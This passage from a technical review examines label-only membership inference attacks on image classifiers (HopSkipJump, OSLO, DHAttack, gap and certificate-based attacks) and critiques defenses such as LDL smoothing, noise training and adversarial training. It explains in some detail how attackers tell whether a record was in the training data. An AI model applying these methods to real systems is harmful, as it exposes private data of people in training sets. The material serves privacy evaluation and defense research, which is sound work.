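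The subtraction requires consistent distances, and untargeted HopSkipJump often misses the nearest part of the boundary. Xu and Tan therefore begin a separate search toward every other class and drop the least promising classes as they go. They tested the method on correctly classified records, with a CIFAR-10 network trained on 50,000 images. The AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.72, and the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from zero to 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, this true positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. With ordinary HopSkipJump distances, the subtraction raised the AUC on both datasets but gave true positive rates of only 0.2% and zero.

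These rates are based on very few records. The test sets had 1,000 images, half of them members, so 1.4% is seven members and 0.6% is three. A false positive rate of 0.1% among 500 non-members allows no false positives. The experiments did not include a noise-based defense, although one could weaken a method this sensitive to inconsistent distances.

The OSLO attack tests the boundary distance with a single query instead of measuring it. The attacker trains several substitute models without the target record, then uses them to alter the image just enough that models that never saw the original should misclassify it. The attacker sends the altered image to the target model once. If the label is still correct, the record is probably a member of the training set. On CIFAR-100, with a network trained on 25,000 images, OSLO found 6.7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 0.3%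 for the best earlier label-only attack.

### DHAttack and the fixed direction

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, combine a baseline for each record with a measurement that takes far fewer queries. Their attack, DHAttack, moves every image in a straight line toward the same all-white image and records where the label changes, rather than searching for the nearest boundary point.

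The attacker divides the line into equal steps, 30 by default, and queries the target model at each step in order until the label is wrong. The attacker has already made the same measurement on 256 shadow models trained without the record and fitted a normal distribution to the results. The membership score is the share of this distribution that lies below the target model's distance. For example, if the label changes after 9 steps on average in the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 3, and after 15 steps in the target model, the score is 0.98.

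The table compares DHAttack with the two earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained on 10,000 images. It gives the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, with the AUC in parentheses. Random guessing would give a true positive rate of 0.1% and an AUC of 0.5.

| Attack | Queries per record | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise robustness | 100–1,000 | 0.17% (0.700) | 0.14% (0.608) | 0.15% (0.647) |
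| HopSkipJump distance | 6,500–11,000 | 0.19% (0.725) | 0.17% (0.694) | 0.18% (0.702) |
| DHAttack | 30–50 | 1.56% (0.719) | 2.58% (0.752) | 2.93% (0.750) |

DHAttack's AUC is only slightly higher than that of the HopSkipJump attack, and on VGG-16 it is slightly lower. But at low false-positive rates, DHAttack identifies 8 to 16 times as many members of the training set.

The low query count leaves out the work done before the attack, when the attacker sends 20,000 other images to the target model and trains 256 shadow models on its answers. Skipping these queries lowers the true positive rate on VGG-16 only from 1.56% to 1.38%, but using one shadow model instead of 256 lowers it to 0.32%. DHAttack's advantage over earlier attacks is also smaller on data other than images. On the Purchase dataset, it found 0.34% of members, compared with 0.21% for the best earlier attack.

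Because DHAttack uses a fixed direction, it needs neither a binary search nor an estimate of the boundary's normal, the operations that noise disrupts most. A wrong label can still end the count too early, but the first queries are close to the original record, where such errors are rare unless the record lies near the boundary. LDL is a defense that averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of each query. In a test on VGG-16, it reduced DHAttack's true positive rate from 1.56% to 0.54% and the rates of the earlier attacks to about 0.15%. Li and colleagues explain that LDL shifts their measurement by only a few steps. DHAttack's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.62, about the same as for the other attacks.

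Noise during training was more effective. Differentially private training with little noise reduced DHAttack's true positive rate to 0.20% and its AUC to 0.54, even though ε was 1,523, far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. It also reduced the network's test accuracy from 75.6% to 58.1%. Most of that loss came from limiting each record's influence, which alone lowered accuracy to 57.5% and left the AUC at 0.71.

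*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses a version of the fixed-direction method as its baseline for an attacker who sees only labels.

### How much depends on overfitting

Most of these experiments used models that overfit far more than a company would normally accept. The VGG-16 network in the DHAttack experiments correctly classified 100% of its CIFAR-10 training images and 75.6% of new ones. On CIFAR-100, its test accuracy was 29.6%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues kept the small training sets of earlier work to test whether labels alone suffice where score-based attacks succeed. They found that every attack weakened as the training set grew, and left larger sets to future research.

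Li and colleagues tested how DHAttack's success changed with the number of CIFAR-10 images used to train MobileNetV2. With 10,000 images, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 32 percentage points, and the attack found 4.0% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. With 30,000 images, the gap was 17 points and the attack found 0.96%. On two traffic-sign networks with gaps of 8 and 7 points, it found 0.68% and 0.16%, and its AUC was below 0.58. The earlier attacks found at most 0.14% on either network, barely more than the 0.1% expected from guessing.

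The use of overfitted models extends beyond tests of label-only attacks. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 13 influential membership attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 with enough information to judge, 27 used models whose training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions.

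Jebreel and colleagues argue in part that members are usually rare among the people an attacker might investigate. DHAttack's best result in the table is a true positive rate of 2.93% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 10% of candidates are members, 77% of the people it flags would be members. For the traffic-sign network where its true positive rate was 0.16%, the share would be 15%. Jebreel and colleagues require a share of at least 95%, so that a person who is flagged could not plausibly deny membership.

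They also argue that an attacker cannot infer a person's private attributes with certainty unless the training data cover the whole population, in which case everyone is known to be a member. This argument is weaker when membership is itself the secret, as with a model trained only on cancer patients. Even an uncertain guess that someone is a member could then do harm, so a defense should be judged by how much it lowers the attacker's accuracy.

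## Does smoothing hide who was in the training data?

The most direct test is LDL, a defense that averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of each query. Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022) designed it for operators who can't retrain a model whose predicted labels leak membership. It aims to make members and non-members need perturbations of similar size before their predicted labels change. In the tests reported in *LDL*, label-only attackers who didn't know the records' true labels did little better than guessing. But the paper's figures for one dataset imply that an attacker who does know the true labels could do almost as well as without LDL, using a single query per record.

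### How LDL works

LDL adds Gaussian noise to each copy, averages the logits (the raw class scores that a network converts into confidence scores), and returns the label with the highest average. This label can differ from the one a majority vote would return. If nine copies favor label A over B by 1 point each and a tenth favors B by 20, a vote returns A but the average favors B. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns the most frequent label, so it does not cover LDL in this form.

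Rajabi and colleagues nevertheless explain LDL using that theorem's image of a sphere around each input within which the label cannot change. Even for the ideal smoothed classifier g, these spheres differ in size. At a noise variance σ² of 0.02 (σ ≈ 0.14), the certified radius is 0.44 for a record whose noisy copies get the same label 99.9% of the time, but 0.04 for one whose copies agree 60% of the time. Members would tend to get larger spheres because an overfitted model is more confident about them.

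The experiments used four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB traffic signs, and Face) and three binary-feature datasets (Purchase, Location, and Texas). Some attackers measured boundary distance with HopSkipJump, and others added random noise to about 1,000 copies of each record. A third group had no known members to learn from, so they trained a substitute model and took their distance threshold from it.

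The researchers also distinguished "strong" attackers, who know the true labels, from "weak" ones, who don't. A strong attacker can treat any misclassified record as a non-member. A weak attacker has to assume that the model classifies the unaltered record correctly, and so can't use the model's mistakes.

With LDL in place, the HopSkipJump attack succeeded about as often as the gap attack when the attacker knew the true labels, and about 50% of the time when the attacker did not. The random-noise attack was weaker without LDL, but LDL needed more noise to counter it. Rajabi and colleagues report that, on a CIFAR-10 network trained on 2,000 images, LDL with little noise reduced the attack's success more than several training-time defenses did and kept the network's accuracy. More noise reduced the attack's success further but lowered accuracy.

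### A fitted curve

Rajabi and colleagues also give a formula for the attack success rate under LDL:

1/2 + (1 − h(σ²)) × (TPR − FPR)/2

TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. Without h, the formula is simply the definition of the attack success rate. If the two rates come from the undefended model, h is the share of the attacker's advantage over guessing that the noise removes. The researchers require h to be 0 without noise and to rise toward 1 as the noise grows, but they don't derive it from the model or the attack. Instead, they fit two curves to their measurements:

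h₁(σ²) = 1 − exp(−4.88σ²)

h₂(σ²) = 1.34/(1 + exp(−12.93(σ² − 0.1)))

They report that both curves agree with the measurements for σ² between 0 and 0.2. Yet at σ² = 0.02, LDL removes 9% of the attacker's advantage according to the first curve and 35% according to the second. The second curve also violates their own conditions. It equals 0.29 when there is no noise, and it exceeds 1 when σ² is above about 0.18, which would make the attack worse than guessing.

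The formula therefore summarizes some experiments and does not set an upper bound on how well another attack could do. Rajabi and colleagues acknowledge that LDL has no formal guarantee and leave a precise account of its protection as an open problem.

### Similar distances can still separate the groups

Smoothing may not hide membership even if members and non-members then need perturbations of similar size, because a membership attack depends on which records are farther from the boundary, not on how much farther they are. Suppose smoothing changes every boundary distance D to 1 + D/10, and an attacker measures three members and three non-members.

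| Record | Distance without smoothing | Distance with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| Member 2 | 0.8 | 1.08 |
| Member 3 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Non-member 1 | 0.6 | 1.06 |
| Non-member 2 | 0.3 | 1.03 |
| Non-member 3 | 0.1 | 1.01 |

On average, members are 2.4 times as far from the boundary as non-members without smoothing, but only 5% farther with it. In both columns, though, the member is farther away in eight of the nine member/non-member pairs, so both AUCs are 0.89.

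The attack success rate can still appear to fall sharply. On the original distances, a threshold of 0.7 catches two of the three members and no non-members, for a success rate of 83%. If the attacker keeps this threshold after the operator turns on smoothing, all six distances exceed it and the success rate falls to 50%. Raising the threshold to 1.07 restores the 83% success rate. The attacker can adjust the threshold in this way for any strictly increasing change in the distances, because such a change preserves their order.

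It is unclear whether the attackers in the LDL experiments adjusted their thresholds in this way. Rajabi and colleagues write that the HopSkipJump attacker estimates the best threshold from known members and non-members, but not whether this happened before or after they applied LDL. In the substitute-model experiment, they applied LDL to both the substitute and the target, so the attacker could have tuned the threshold on a smoothed model, but they don't say whether it did. If the thresholds came from undefended models, a shift in the distances alone could explain a 50% success rate.

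Another of their experiments is better evidence for LDL because it needs no threshold. They perturbed members and non-members with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the model's error. Across a range of perturbation sizes, the smoothed CIFAR-10 networks misclassified the two groups at similar rates. If the rates were identical at every size, no threshold on this kind of distance could separate the groups. But if an attacker with true labels still did about as well as the gap attack, the rates can't have been identical for that attacker.

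Smoothing can hide membership if it changes the order of the distances to the boundary. It doesn't in a linear model, because the boundary stays where it was, but it might in a deep network. Suppose a network has memorized a mislabeled CIFAR-10 image by giving the wrong label to a small ball around it and the right label everywhere else. At σ² = 0.02, nearly every noisy copy lands about 7.8 away from the image. If the ball's radius is much smaller than that, LDL returns the surrounding label instead of the memorized one.

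Smoothing can also make the order harder to measure. In the table, an error of up to 0.04 in each distance could not change the order of the original values, but it could easily change the order of the smoothed ones. HopSkipJump makes such errors when labels near the boundary are random, so some of LDL's protection may come from poor measurements. An attacker can reduce these errors with more queries or with an attack built for noisy labels, such as PopSkipJump. Rajabi and colleagues did not use PopSkipJump or any other search designed for noise.

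### The gap attack on a smoothed model

In the gap attack, an attacker who knows the true labels ignores distances and checks whether the model classifies a record correctly. For the image datasets, Rajabi and colleagues compared LDL with the gap attack's success rate on the undefended model. But smoothing changes the model's accuracy on members and non-members, and therefore the attack's success rate, so the comparison should use the smoothed model's accuracies.

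The researchers report these accuracies for the three datasets with binary features, where LDL flips each feature with probability p instead of adding Gaussian noise. The last column is calculated from their figures using the gap-attack formula.

| Dataset | Flip probability p | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on non-members | Reported attack success | Gap attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
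| Purchase | no defense | 100% | 65.5% | 85.75% | 67.25% |
| Purchase | 0.0166 | 59% | 13.5% | 69% | 72.75% |
| Location | no defense | 100% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Location | 0.0022 | 100% | 30% | 91.25% | 85% |
| Location | 0.011 | 98.5% | 15.5% | 80.25% | 91.5% |
| Texas | no defense | 100% | 54.5% | 83.5% | 72.75% |
| Texas | 0.00016 | 54.5% | 26.5% | 69.5% | 64% |
| Texas | 0.00032 | 36% | 17% | 62% | 59.5% |

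On Location, the stronger noise appears to reduce the attack's success from 92.5% to 80.25%. But the gap attack succeeds 91.5% of the time against the same smoothed model, so an attacker who knows the true labels loses only one percentage point. The noise lowered accuracy by 39.5 points for non-members and 1.5 points for members, which made a correct prediction a much better sign of membership.

Purchase follows the same pattern less strongly. The gap attack's success rises from 67.25% to 72.75%, above the reported 69%. The best available attack's success still falls from 85.75% to 72.75%, but the model's accuracy on new records drops to 13.5%. On Texas, the gap attack and the reported attack both get weaker, and LDL does reduce the leak. However, accuracy is again low, with the model classifying only 17% of new records correctly at the stronger setting.

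Rajabi and colleagues do not state whether the attacker in these tests knew the true labels. An attacker who knew them could always at least match the gap attack's success rate. The reported rates of 80.25% on Location and 69% on Purchase are lower than that, so the attacker must have lacked the labels or used them poorly. Either way, these figures understate the risk from someone who knows the labels. It is often realistic to assume an attacker does, because a person who already has a full record may also know the diagnosis or category that goes with it.

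The researchers note that accuracy suffers on these datasets and suggest that a discrete version of Gaussian noise might preserve it better. The smoothed image networks' accuracy on new images fell more gradually as the noise variance increased, though the loss was steeper on GTSRB and Face, where the researchers expect more overfitting. The gap attack on a smoothed image model also depends on its accuracy on members, so a fall in accuracy on new images does not by itself show whether the leak grew or shrank.

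### Testing the distance with one query

If LDL works partly by confusing the boundary search, an attack that doesn't search on the target model should be harder to stop. *OSLO* queries the target only once and does all its searching on the attacker's own surrogate networks, which have several designs. It uses some of them to find the direction in which to change the image and others, called validation models, to determine when to stop.

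The attacker can change each pixel by up to 80 of the 255 intensity levels, one level at a time. After each adjustment, the attacker checks how confident the validation models are in the correct label, and stops when this confidence falls below a chosen value, such as 1%. The attacker then sends the image to the target and classifies the record as a member if the target still labels it correctly. A lower stopping value produces larger changes, so the attacker finds fewer members but also mistakes fewer non-members for members.

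On CIFAR-100, OSLO found 18.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the best earlier label-only attack found 2.7%. On CIFAR-10, when OSLO was set to find 5% of members, 96.2% of the records it flagged were members, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier attack at a similar setting. Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means one non-member was wrongly flagged.

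The OSLO paper tests six defenses on CIFAR-10, none of which adds noise to queries. MemGuard, which leaves labels unchanged, had no effect. The other five (L1 and L2 regularization, dropout, adversarial regularization and differentially private training) act during training, and they reduced membership leakage only at settings strong enough to lower the model's accuracy.

A further test shows what can happen when an attacker adapts to adversarial training, a defense that moves the boundary. The table gives OSLO's results on CIFAR-10.

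| Target network | Attacker's surrogates | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 15.7% | 0.7% |

With ordinary surrogates, the perturbations were too small to change the more robust target's predictions, so OSLO flagged more than half of the non-members as members. Once the attacker trained the surrogates the same way as the target, OSLO found twice as many members as it had on the ordinary network, with slightly fewer false positives.

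An attacker could respond to LDL in the same way, by smoothing the validation models with the same noise before deciding how far to change each image. This would restore the attack if smoothing only moved the boundary outward, but not if it erased the difference between models that had trained on the record and models that had not. OSLO's altered images may also land far enough from the boundary that the smoothed model's randomness rarely changes their labels. These are predictions, since the published tests of OSLO did not include a smoothed target.

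### Tests beyond LDL's own

Researchers outside the team that developed LDL tested it against DHAttack, the fixed-direction attack by Li and colleagues. DHAttack's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.62, so LDL changed the order of the scores and did more than shift them all together. But DHAttack compares each record with shadow models, so smoothing only the target model could change the order. An attacker who also smoothed the shadow models might recover some of the lost AUC.

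Without a defense, the gap attack would also score an AUC of 0.62 on the same VGG-16 network. This fits Rajabi and colleagues' finding that LDL reduces a distance attack to about the level of the gap attack. At a 0.1% false positive rate, however, DHAttack still found 0.54% of members, more than five times as many as guessing would find.

*Double-Dip* (Rajabi, Asokraj and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the team that developed LDL, combines smoothing with transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on a large public dataset. The team trained networks on 500 or 1,000 images, few enough that overfitting is severe. With 500 GTSRB images and a ResNet-18, transfer learning reduced the success rate of a HopSkipJump attack from 77.2% to 54.1%. Adding smoothing reduced it to 50.0%, and the team reports that accuracy on new images did not fall.

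Most of this improvement came before any smoothing. Transfer learning raised accuracy on new traffic signs from 42.0% to 89.2%, which greatly narrowed the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. If the network still classified all of its training images correctly after smoothing, the gap attack would succeed 55.4% of the time. For the true success rate of an attacker with labels to be 50%, accuracy on training images would also have to fall to about 89%. The paper reports accuracy only on new images, so we can't tell whether smoothing closed the gap or the attacker failed to detect it.

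Studies of other defenses that modify queries or answers provide less evidence about attacks that use only hard labels. *Diffence* (Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr, 2023) adds noise to an input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The target network receives a reconstruction that differs in small details from any image it trained on. This lowered the AUC of attacks on undefended models by an average of 14% across three datasets. But the defense keeps only reconstructions that get the same label as the original, so an attacker who sees only labels gets the same ones as without the defense. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly counter label-only attacks. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) adds noise mainly where the model's predictions are most confident. Its experiments include six types of attack,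 all of which use more than the label.

The choice of attack can greatly affect how many members are found, as tests of a defense called HAMP show. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) describes HAMP, which replaces the model's confidence scores with low scores taken from random inputs but keeps the classes in their original order. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) first attacked it with LiRA, a standard method that compares a record's score with those from shadow models. LiRA found 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. Aerni and colleagues then ignored the scores and checked whether the model correctly labeled 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image. This label-only attack found almost three times as many members.

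Unlike HAMP, LDL changes labels, so this result does not imply that LDL fails. It does show why a defense should be tested against attacks designed for it. An attack designed for LDL would retune thresholds on smoothed models, use true labels where available, and measure distances with a method that tolerates noise.

### When few false accusations are allowed

The LDL and Double-Dip papers report only average success rates. Testing either defense with the usual HopSkipJump attack at a low false positive rate would add little, because the attack barely works at that rate even without a defense, so any defense would look successful. *MIST* (2023) measured the attack on undefended AlexNet, an older image network, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The ratio of true to false positives, which is 1 for guessing, was 1.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100, even though the AUCs were 0.64 and 0.83.

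*Chameleon* (2023) listed label-only attacks at low false positive rates as an open problem for attackers who can't tamper with the training data. OSLO and DHAttack have since made such tests possible. So far, the main evidence on LDL at these rates is the DHAttack figure of 0.54%, which comes from a network with a 24-point gap between training and test accuracy.

An attack's average success rate over a dataset can hide the people most at risk, even when it is measured at a low false positive rate. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 CIFAR-10 models without a special defense and attacked each image separately. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack found about 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the cases where that image was in the training set. The most exposed images tended to be mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

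To test defenses without training thousands of models, one study inserted 500 deliberately mislabeled images into the training data and measured the attack on those alone. On this test, HAMP and two other defenses that had looked fairly private exposed between about 30% and 70% of the inserted images. The test would also suit LDL. If a network memorizes a mislabeled image as a small island in a region with another label, smoothing might erase the island and protect the image. If the island extends farther than the noise, LDL would leave the image exposed, even if the attack's average success rate were close to 50%.

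## Can smoothing make membership easier to infer?

LDL adds noise to the queries to an existing model and returns only a label. An operator who smooths a model for robustness usually also trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the training records, to keep it accurate under noise, and may give users a certified radius along with each label. Both steps could help an attacker infer whether a record was in the training data.

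### Certificates as membership scores

Anyone who knows σ can convert a certified radius into a vote share. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), computing Φ(R/σ) recovers the operator's lower bound on pA. At σ = 0.25, for example, a radius of 0.32 corresponds to a share of 90%.

The noise-robustness attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimates a similar share, and with 300 noisy copies its distance estimate is typically off by about 9% of σ. If an operator certifies the record with 100,000 noisy copies and publishes the radius, the error falls to about 0.5% of σ and the attacker sends only one query, so limiting queries would not help. A voted classifier that returns only labels does not reveal this share, although an abstention shows that the vote was close.

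The operator can calculate how well the simplest attack of this kind would work. Suppose the attacker knows the true label and calls a record a member if the operator certifies that label to a radius of at least r. The attack's true positive rate is then the certified accuracy on training records at r, and its false positive rate is the certified accuracy on new records. Its success rate is

1/2 + (certified training accuracy at r − certified test accuracy at r)/2

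The networks that Voráček and Hein tested at σ = 0.25 certified 60.2% of CIFAR-10 test images to a radius of 0.5. If such a network certified 90% of its training images to the same radius, the attack would succeed 64.9% of the time. Researchers usually report certified accuracy only for test images, but an operator has the training images too and can compare the two accuracies at every value of r before publishing any radii.

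### Average radii of members and non-members

In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, Li and Zhang computed certified radii for 24 ordinary networks, six on each of four image datasets. The table gives the average radii for CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Average radius, members | Average radius, non-members | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.139 | 0.120 | 1.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.187 | 0.145 | 1.29 |
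| 1,500 | 0.140 | 0.117 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0.119 | 1.52 |
| 500 | 0.1036 | 0.1032 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.181 | 0.091 | 2.00 |

Members had the larger average on 23 of the 24 networks. The exception was a face-recognition network trained on 350 images, with averages of 0.057 for members and 0.061 for non-members. Chance could explain this reversal, because the comparison used at most 100 images from each group.

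The difference between the groups does not follow the size of the training set closely. It nearly vanishes for the network trained on 500 images, even though training on 500 images should lead to more overfitting than training on 3,000. Li and Zhang note that the radii are only estimated lower bounds, and they draw conclusions only from the overall trend.

Averages also don't determine how well an attacker could classify individual records as members or non-members. Suppose every member had a radius of 0.18, while half of the non-members had 0.18 and half had zero because the classifier mislabels them. The averages would be 0.18 and 0.09, the same as for the most overfitted network, and the AUC would be 0.75. The gap attack would do equally well without any certificate. But if all members had radii between 0.15 and 0.21 and all non-members between 0.06 and 0.12, the averages could be the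 same and the AUC would be 1.

Nearly equal averages do not rule out a leak either. If every member had a radius of 0.1036, while 90% of non-members had 0.05 and the rest had 0.58, the averages would almost match, but an attack based on the radii would have an AUC of 0.9. Li and Zhang did not test such an attack, so their table does not show whether the radii leak membership.

Their boundary search separated members from non-members much more clearly than the certified radii did. On the network trained on 100 images, HopSkipJump needed perturbations almost ten times as long for members as for non-members, whereas the average certified radii differed by a factor of two. This may be because a network trained without noise often mislabels noisy images, including noisy copies of its training records. Training on noisy copies could therefore make the certificates reveal more about membership.

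Keeping the certificates secret may not be enough to prevent this attack. Li and Zhang also trained copies of their CIFAR networks on more than 40,000 other images labeled by the original networks. The records under attack were not used to train the copies, but members of the original training set still had larger average radii than non-members on 11 of the 12 copies. On the copy of the network trained on 100 images, the averages were 0.182 for members and 0.085 for non-members, close to those on the original. An attacker who can make that many queries could compute radii without the operator's help, though the experiment did not include a smoothed target.

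### Training on altered copies

Training on noisy copies is a form of data augmentation, in which a network learns from altered versions of each record as well as the original. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that augmentation can make membership easier to infer, even though it usually reduces overfitting, which should make membership harder to infer.

"Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks" tested networks trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and on copies of those images shifted by a few pixels. Shifts totaling five pixels gave 21 versions of each image, including the original, and raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%. The boundary-distance attack and the attack that uses confidence scores both became less accurate. But another attack, which sends the network shifted copies of an image and checks which ones it labels correctly, became more accurate. It did better against this network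 than the confidence attack did against the network trained without shifts. The network overfitted less to the original images, but it had also learned to recognize the shifted copies.

The experiment was designed to show the largest possible leak. The network was trained on every shifted copy in every pass through the data, and the attack worked best when the attacker guessed the size of the shift correctly. A more realistic test used a ResNet-28 training method that can reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with random flips, shifts and masked patches. In that test, the attack that queried altered copies matched or outperformed the confidence attack. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) supports the idea in theory. It derives an optimal attack for models trained with augmentation and uses it to design attacks that classify a set of altered copies together.

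Unlike shifts, Gaussian noise does not produce a short list of copies for a network to memorize. In 100 passes through the data, the network trains on 100 different noisy versions of each image. At σ = 0.25, two noisy versions of the same CIFAR-10 image are typically about 20 apart in Euclidean distance, so an attacker will never send one that was used in training. The attack can work only if the network has learned to give the right label throughout the region where a training image's noisy copies fall, and does so less reliably for new images.

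An attacker would probably still do best by sending noisy copies. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022), who are not the DHAttack team, queried networks with ten cropped and flipped versions of each image. This improved the attack when the networks had trained on crops and flips, and weakened it when they had not. For a network trained with noise, the matching queries are noisy copies, and the operator already sends thousands of them through the network to compute a certificate.

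### Leakage from adversarial training

Evidence from other robust training methods is more concerning. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference attacks on networks trained with six methods that protect against small changes to every pixel. Three were forms of adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The other three minimize a proven upper bound on the network's error near each training record, and so provide certificates.

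For the certified networks, Song and colleagues designed an attack similar to one on published radii. The verification method gives a lower bound on the network's confidence in the correct label across all inputs within the allowed distance of a record. If this bound is high, the attacker calls the record a member.

Song and colleagues report that all six methods increased membership leakage, measured by the attacker's advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate). The advantage was up to 2 times as large as with ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 times on Yale Face. The 4.5-fold increase must have come from a certified method, because the three forms of adversarial training reached at most 3.2 on Yale Face.

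The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results for adversarial training. The altered images are adversarial examples in which each pixel value changes by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The last column gives the success rate of the more successful of two attacks. One attack uses the network's confidence on the original image, and the other uses its confidence on the altered image.

| Training method | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on altered members | Accuracy on altered new images | Attack success |
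| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100% | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 100% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Distributional variant | 100% | 90.1% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based variant | 99.5% | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

Standard adversarial training made the network robust around its training images, but it was robust around fewer than half of new images. An attacker could exploit this difference using only the network's labels, by guessing that an image is a member whenever the network labels its altered copy correctly. This would succeed 74.7% of the time, almost as often as the attack that uses confidence scores. The gap attack, which uses unaltered images, would succeed only 56.4% of the time. However, Song and colleagues used full access to the network to create the altered images.

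Li and colleagues confirmed the effect with LiRA, the shadow-model attack that exposed HAMP's weakness. At a 0.1% false positive rate, standard adversarial training raised the share of members LiRA identified from 8.2% to 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.2% to 68.6% on CIFAR-100. But more robust networks did not always leak more. On CIFAR-10, a variant called AWP, which also makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights, classified more adversarial images correctly than standard adversarial training (45.9% versus 38.8%) and exposed fewer members (10.6% versus 23.8%).

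These results may not carry over to smoothing. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each record, which can force the network to bend its boundary around that record. Noise training uses random changes, and a network can label almost all of them correctly while still failing on the worst one. But the random changes are much larger. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9, while an adversarial change of 8 steps per pixel has a length of at most 1.7.

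### Training with Gaussian noise

There is a good theoretical reason to expect noise training to protect members. Consider a linear model that predicts a number y as wᵀx and minimizes the squared error. With Gaussian noise ε added to x, the expected error on one record is

E[(y − wᵀ(x + ε))²] = (y − wᵀx)² + σ²‖w‖²

The noise adds a penalty on large weights that is exactly L2 regularization. In tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, L2 regularization was one of the two defenses that consistently reduced membership inference. Noise is not exactly equivalent to L2 regularization in deep networks, but it can still make it harder for them to fit individual records.

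*On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2020) tested this directly by training image networks with different amounts of noise. Its main attack calls a record a member if the network's error on it is below the average for training records. The table converts the relative changes reported in the paper into accuracies and success rates.

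| Dataset | σ in training | Test accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 92.6% | 54.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 88.8% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 81.9% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 72.8% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 57.3% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.025 | 53.6% | 78.7% |

Stronger noise reduced the attack's success but considerably lowered accuracy on the harder datasets. Very weak noise gave no protection. With σ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the attack did about as well as before, and a second attack's advantage rose slightly, from 18.5% to 20.2%.

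Kaya and colleagues doubt that the noise prevented overfitting. With full access to the network, they took records on which it was not confident and measured how far each had to move before it became confident. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average distance was 55% shorter for members than for non-members. With σ at 0.05 it was 56% shorter, even though the attack's success had fallen by eight percentage points. They suggest that the noise only hides the regions where the network is confident, so a better attack might still find them. On Fashion-MNIST, however, stronger noise reduced the difference from 46% to 12%, so it seems to have removed much of the leak. Neither of their attacks queried the network with noisy copies, although the experiment with shifted images suggests that those queries would reveal the most.

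Kaya and Dumitras (2021) later studied seven forms of augmentation in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?* They found that augmentation chosen to improve accuracy did not reduce the risk of membership inference. Strong augmentation did reduce it but lowered accuracy, and its effect resembled that of training for less time.

Other studies disagree about how augmentation affects privacy. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) found less leakage with augmentation on six datasets, even when the attacker queried altered copies. But it left out attacks that use labels, on the grounds that an altered copy gets the same label as the original. The attack on shifted images works because the labels sometimes differ. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) also found that augmentation weakened its attack, though the attacker's shadow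 models used different alterations from the target, which may have contributed. Li and Zhang found that augmentation reduced overfitting but not leakage.

Li and colleagues argue that many earlier studies, including those by Song and by Kaya, used attacks that miss the records most at risk. On CIFAR-100, a simple confidence attack found 0.08% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, while LiRA found 25.7%.

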